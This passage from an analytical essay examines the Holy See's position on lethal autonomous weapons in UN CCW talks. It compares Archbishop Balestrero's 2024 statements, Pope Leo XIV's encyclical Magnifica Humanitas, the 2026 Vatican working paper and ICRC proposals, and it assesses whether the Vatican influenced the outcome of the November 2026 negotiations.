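Balestrero changed his basis for sorting weapons between the two speeches. In March he wanted the group to work on prohibitions and regulations according to a weapon's degree of autonomy. In August he supported the chair's approach, and said it would help to identify systems that are "wholly or partially incompatible with IHL" and set prohibitions and restrictions accordingly. He seems to have meant that states should ban a weapon that nobody could ever use lawfully, and restrict one that is lawful only in some places. For example, a drone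 that confuses farm trucks with military ones might be acceptable over an empty desert but not near a village.

These two standards can give opposite results. An automatic gun that protects a warship from missiles is highly autonomous but usually lawful. A drone that does far less on its own may be unlawful if its sensors cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. By August, Balestrero had moved from Francis's main concern, whether a human being decides, towards the lawyers' concern, whether the attack is legal.

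This made agreement more likely, because every government at the talks accepts IHL. But a weapon that can never comply with IHL is already illegal to use, so a ban on such weapons does little more than name them. Naming them has some value, since governments rarely admit that their own weapons are unlawful. The larger problem is that a test based on IHL weakens the Holy See's own argument. Arkin's robot would pass that test if it obeyed the law perfectly, and Tomasi had said in 2014 that this was not enough. Balestrero's proposal keeps Tomasi's objection only in a final clause about "taking into account broader ethical considerations", and Balestrero did not say which weapons those considerations would rule out.

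In March he had given a different answer to people who hope that better weapons will spare civilians. He said that more sophisticated arms are not a lasting solution, even when they are meant to reduce collateral damage, because war begins in the human heart. Jurkovič had argued similarly in 2016. This argument is a poor reply to Arkin, who never claimed that robots would end war. While wars continue, a weapon that killed fewer civilians would still be an improvement.

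The mission's 2015 paper contains a better test than either of Balestrero's. It recommends prohibiting systems that are both lethal and able to escape effective human control, rather than autonomy as such, on the grounds that using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can completely control is immoral in itself. This test fits well with Francis's G7 warning about the limits of human control over advanced AI, and it would also cover some weapons that are only partly autonomous.

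Balestrero then welcomed the phrases "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the rolling text but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of them. The request was fair, because a government can call almost any arrangement appropriate. He proposed no definitions, although his delegation had already produced two.

The first is in the mission's working paper of April 2016 and in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. The working paper says human control over a robot can be significant if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, and if the surroundings, everything in them and all the machine's possible behaviours are known. The drone that hunts armoured vehicles along a road for forty minutes would not meet these conditions, because nobody can know everything that will happen on a road in wartime.

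Putzer supplied the second in 2021, when he explained each adjective in the phrase that Francis later used. In Zengarini's account, adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point in research, development and use. Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never act against the main purpose or result that the people in charge have set. The drone on the road could probably meet all three requirements, provided it stayed within its limits and the commander had properly judged the danger to civilians.

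So the Holy See's own papers conflict on a weapon of the kind that governments disagree about. Balestrero was speaking in a general exchange of views, where delegates do not usually draft definitions, but the Holy See itself lacked the common understanding he wanted from other states.

He also asked the group to keep references to human dignity and ethics "at the core of our deliberations", citing Francis's statement that human dignity itself depends on proper human control over AI. Dignity gives the Holy See a reason to object even to a robot that kills only lawful targets. If a treaty's preamble mentioned dignity, lawyers could use it to interpret the rules that follow, though the mention would not directly forbid anything.

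Balestrero's last argument for ethics came from earlier Vatican diplomats. He cited a conference on autonomous weapons held in Vienna in April 2024 as a sign of an ever-growing "conscience publique that cannot be ignored". The French phrase refers to the "dictates of public conscience" in the Martens clause. Jurkovič had asked in March 2019 how autonomous weapons could respond to those dictates, according to CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019), and Putzer invoked the clause in 2021. The argument is clever because it gives moral opposition some legal relevance without requiring anyone to accept Catholic teaching. But people who attend a conference on autonomous weapons are hardly a representative sample of the public, and opinion surveys from many countries would have been better evidence.

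### After *Antiqua et Nova*

Both speeches came before the note *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican published in January 2025. Searches found no formal statements on LAWS by Balestrero from 2025 or 2026, and no use of the note by him. He was still working on disarmament, and addressed the parties to the cluster munitions convention on 16 September 2025 (Balestrero, 2025, *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*). He may have spoken about LAWS without anyone publishing the text, so it is not certain that he never used the note.

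Other Vatican diplomats did cite *Antiqua et Nova*, including in a statement to the UN Security Council in New York nine days after the cluster munitions speech. There the Holy See (2025) said that technology replacing human judgement in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries". In February 2026 Msgr. Daniel Pacho, not Balestrero, spoke for the Holy See at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva, as reported in Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). The Holy See also asked for the moratorium and a binding treaty in the paper it submitted to the Review Conference that November, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

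## What became of the position after Francis, and did it move governments?

Leo XIV kept Francis's call for a ban on LAWS and set out the moral argument for it in an encyclical, which gives the argument more authority. His diplomats then made a more specific request than Francis had, asking for a ban on LAWS that target people or are likely to kill them by accident, and for regulation of the rest. In November 2026 governments agreed to draft rules but left open whether they would be binding. The experts' text still included some of the language that Archbishop Balestrero had defended in 2024, but the Red Cross and dozens of states had wanted it too, and there is little sign that either pope changed any government's mind.

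### The encyclical

Leo took up the subject early. In December 2025 he warned that political and military leaders were shirking responsibility by leaving life-and-death decisions to machines (Payne, 2026, *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*). Five months later he discussed weapons and AI in part of a chapter on power and peace in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026).

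The main argument is in no. 198, which the American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo wrote that calculation cannot replace moral judgement, which takes conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". He concluded that nobody may "entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems".

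Francis's texts already included conscience and responsibility. Leo's addition of recognition is useful because Francis never fully explained why a person might have a claim not to die by a machine's choice. Leo's answer seems to be that anyone who kills a person must at least have recognised that person as a human being, which software that matches a shape to a target profile does not do.

A gunner who fires at map coordinates does not think about the people he is firing at either. Leo partly accepted this point, since he wrote in the same paragraph that any technology for attacking "without seeing the face of human beings" makes conflict easier to start. That applies to artillery and cruise missiles, which he did not ask anyone to give up. He could reply that the gunner could at least have thought about those people, and is to blame for not doing so.

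Leo also wrote that lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and must not pass to "opaque or automated processes" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). "Self-aware" is odd English, but the Portuguese version of Payne's article has *consciente*, "conscious", so Leo probably meant that the person in control must know what he is doing and not approve strikes by reflex. The word "opaque" extends the rule beyond LAWS, because an officer who approves every strike on the advice of a program he cannot understand would also break it.

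Leo's policy demands were milder. In no. 197, reproduced by CCJR (2026), an American network of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, he asked for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare. The bishops' summary of no. 200 lists a clear chain of human responsibility, human control over lethal force, and a shared international framework to curb the arms race. None of these is a ban on LAWS. Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare* adds that he worried about responsibility being split among algorithms, operators, governments and private contractors. Including contractors was sensible, because a law that holds only the commander responsible does not cover the company that trained the software.

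The encyclical drew more attention for paragraph 192, where Leo called the "just war" theory "outdated" because people had used it to justify any kind of war. He kept the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Five paragraphs later he relied on one of the theory's tests, that force must be a last resort, and repeated the argument from *Antiqua et Nova* that autonomous weapons undermine this principle by making war easier to wage. He seems to object more to how governments use the theory than to its content.

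### The appeal to the states in Geneva

On 30 October 2026, two weeks before the Review Conference, Leo encouraged the states meeting in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). He also recalled what Francis had told the G7. Like Francis, he presented the ban as the end of a process, but he differed from Francis in speaking of banning the weapons themselves, not only their use, and in naming the meeting where he wanted governments to act.

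The moral rule now has the authority of an encyclical, but the call for a ban is still in a lesser form of teaching, and Catholics have more room to disagree about it.

In the same appeal Leo said that AI must be "disarmed", a word he had first explained when he presented the encyclical in May. Leo XIV (2026) said then that he had chosen a strong word to get people's attention, and he compared the task with nuclear disarmament. The comparison gets attention but gives negotiators little help, because inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium but could not tell by looking at a remotely piloted drone whether a software update had turned it into a LAWS. By November the Holy See was explaining the word more modestly. According to PCh24.pl's account of the working paper, *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), disarming technology means holding back some technical possibilities, or putting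 them under common limits, where they threaten human dignity or peace.

### What the Holy See asked for in November

The Holy See put its position to the Seventh Review Conference in a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. The Geneva mission, which Balestrero heads, published it. Press accounts attribute the paper to the Holy See and name no speaker, so Balestrero's personal part in it is unknown. Payne dates it to 19 November, the fourth day of a five-day conference. If delegates first saw it then, they had very little time to be persuaded by it before the conference ended.

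InfoVaticana and PCh24.pl both report that the paper draws on Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas*, including the passage on moral judgement. Neither outlet reports a quotation from Francis, and InfoVaticana mentions his G7 speech only as its own background. The Holy See still used some of its older language under Leo, again describing battlefields as testing grounds, as Balestrero had in 2024. It also revived the 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation, which Balestrero had left out.

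Two of the paper's arguments could persuade people who have no interest in Catholic teaching. One is the Holy See's warning, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause a rapid escalation that nobody controls. Generals have their own reasons to fear this. Two navies could each have a lawful, well-tested defensive system and still start a war that neither government wanted, because each system reacted to the other faster than an officer could intervene.

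The other argument is that people who rely too much on automatic assessments lose their independent judgement, even when they are formally in charge. Francis suggested something similar at the G7 when he spoke about judges and software, but he did not apply those remarks to weapons.

### Is this narrower than Francis's ban?

The paper calls for a moratorium on developing and using LAWS, and for a "clear and specific prohibition" on systems that "target human beings" and on any whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". According to InfoVaticana, the moratorium would last while states negotiate a treaty that would prohibit those two groups and regulate all other LAWS.

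This appears narrower than Francis's call, which had no exceptions. It would probably still allow a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles, or a Harpy drone sent against a radar with nobody near it.

The clause on accidental casualties reverses much of that. The law of war already forbids an attack if the incidental civilian deaths it may be expected to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording is similar but omits the comparison, and it covers "human" casualties, not just civilian ones. Taken literally, it would forbid using a LAWS that is likely to kill even one passer-by, however important the target, and few LAWS could meet that standard near a town.

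The formula is least clear about weapons that aim at objects with people inside. A lawyer could argue that a drone that hunts armoured vehicles does not target human beings, and that the crew's deaths would not be accidental either. On that reading, the treaty would forbid a drone that might kill a bystander but allow one that is certain to kill soldiers. The Holy See is very unlikely to have meant this, given what Leo wrote about lethal decisions, but a government with such a drone would adopt that sort of reading.

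The ICRC has thought the problem through more carefully. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. It would limit other LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, but a tank is always a military object. The ICRC would therefore accept the drone on the road, subject to other limits. If the Holy See agrees, it has given up part of Francis's position, because tanks have human crews and he said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

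Vatican diplomats had supported partial bans before. In 2023 the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, delivered in New York, backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty against LAWS that work "without human control or oversight". The Holy See Mission repeated the formula in 2024, after the G7 speech, so Francis's broader demand did not replace it. In May 2025, two weeks after Leo's election, the Holy See Mission (2025) again supported a legally binding instrument.

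All these statements distinguished weapons by how much control people had over them. The Holy See seems to have begun distinguishing them by what they target only later. The ICRC had recommended a ban on systems that target people since 2021, so the Vatican probably took the idea from the ICRC or from the many campaigners who had adopted it.

The idea was worth taking because Leo's argument about recognition supports a ban on machines that target people much better than it supports a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons systems. When the target is an incoming missile, there is no person to recognise.

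### The case for responsible use

Governments that oppose a ban say that armed forces can use autonomy responsibly under existing law, and they rarely defend killing by machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate told the experts in September 2026 that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

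There are two good practical arguments on this side. The first is that an enemy can disable remotely piloted drones by jamming their radio links, so an army whose drones can finish an attack alone has a large advantage. For a country under invasion, a moratorium could mean losing ground and lives. The second is that if the difference between a legal and an illegal weapon is in its software, governments that obey the law will give up the weapon, while others may secretly keep it.

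Some Catholics find this persuasive or at least painful. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, described having two identities "on opposite sides of a moral and spiritual battlefield". A Catholic can build a decent case for military AI from Leo's encyclical, which kept the right to self-defence and, like *Antiqua et Nova*, left room for some military uses of AI. A government also has a duty to protect its people, and a commander who launches a tightly limited drone has arguably already made the lethal decision.

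On the other side, Nass (2026) argues in *Machines must never decide over life and death* that a machine without conscience or any understanding of human dignity should never have the power to kill. The American bishops call reducing the risk to soldiers a "laudable goal", but they share the worry in *Antiqua et Nova* that lower risk makes wars easier to start. That worry is a good reason for a rich country to hesitate before buying such weapons, but it is a poor answer to an invaded country, which did not choose the war.

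In a LessWrong discussion of *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical summary and commentary*, one commenter predicted a clash between a "blanket ban" and the Church's concern to relieve suffering. Another replied that Catholic thought rarely gives up a principle to get a better outcome. That is a fair description of Catholic ethics, but it does not settle which principle applies, and a principle against letting machines choose human targets does not require anyone to let a missile hit a hospital.

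The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) opens with Thomas Aquinas, who insisted on making distinctions before he called anything permissible or impermissible. The 2026 working paper makes the right kind of distinction, which answers part of the case for responsible use. An invaded country could still shoot down drones and missiles automatically, provided the system was unlikely to kill anyone by accident. It would have to give up machines that seek out and attack soldiers, which would be a serious loss.

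States could still cheat on a ban on AI weapons. Armies have largely kept to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which also has no inspectors, but they had less reason to cheat because those lasers were never likely to win a war.

### What governments agreed

*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft them, but the governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

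The deadline is much closer to what the treaty's supporters wanted than to the American proposal, but the opponents conceded nothing on legal force. The ICRC had asked for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027, and the Holy See had asked for one with a moratorium in the meantime. Nobody has to stop developing or using LAWS while the experts work, and under the consensus rule Russia or the United States can still insist on a political declaration in 2028.

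### Did the Vatican make a difference?

Comparing the drafts with Balestrero's requests is one way to check whether the position moved governments. In August 2024 he asked the GGE to clarify human judgement and control, and to keep human dignity and ethics at the core of its work.

The GGE on LAWS kept human judgement in its draft text but weakened a prohibition to advice. The rolling text of November 2024, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises, would have prohibited LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the group had dropped that prohibition. The new draft stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. These measures are fairly specific, so Balestrero got some of the clarity he wanted.

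The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. Turkey's remark shows that the report still included control and human judgement, and that Turkey thinks they require little.

When the chair revised the text, he separated ethical considerations from legal obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The December 2025 version requires a human to assess the legal obligations, but requires only "due regard" for ethical considerations. The draft that delegates took into their last session still mentioned ethical considerations, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph mentioning them.

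The appeal to dignity had the least success. The word does not appear in the December 2025 text. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), none of the first ten delegates to respond to the chair's revised report in September 2026 mentioned dignity, and only Portugal's mentioned ethics. The chair had asked them to be brief, so this does not prove that they did not care. But Switzerland and Austria, which both wanted a stronger text, talked about legal soundness and ambition.

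The Vatican's requests that did well had many other supporters, so nobody can isolate its influence. The ICRC insisted in August 2026 that the measures on human judgement "must not be lost", and Armenia's delegate welcomed their retention. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states declared themselves ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70.

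The December 2025 text does not include dignity, the moratorium or the AI organisation, all of which the Holy See wanted and most others did not press for. Proposals with wide support were left out too. The ICRC complained that the 2026 draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

The Vatican could still have influenced governments indirectly, through Catholic voters and politicians. Love (2026) emphasises in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* that Leo wanted citizens and AI builders to take part as well as governments. If such indirect influence had worked by 2025, Catholic countries should have stood out among the treaty's supporters, but they did not clearly do so. That November, the United Nations (2025) published a joint paper on the talks from 44 states, which included Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and Italy but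 also Pakistan, Thailand and Sweden. Poland and Argentina were not among them. This is a crude test, and it predates the encyclical, which has had only a few months to take effect.
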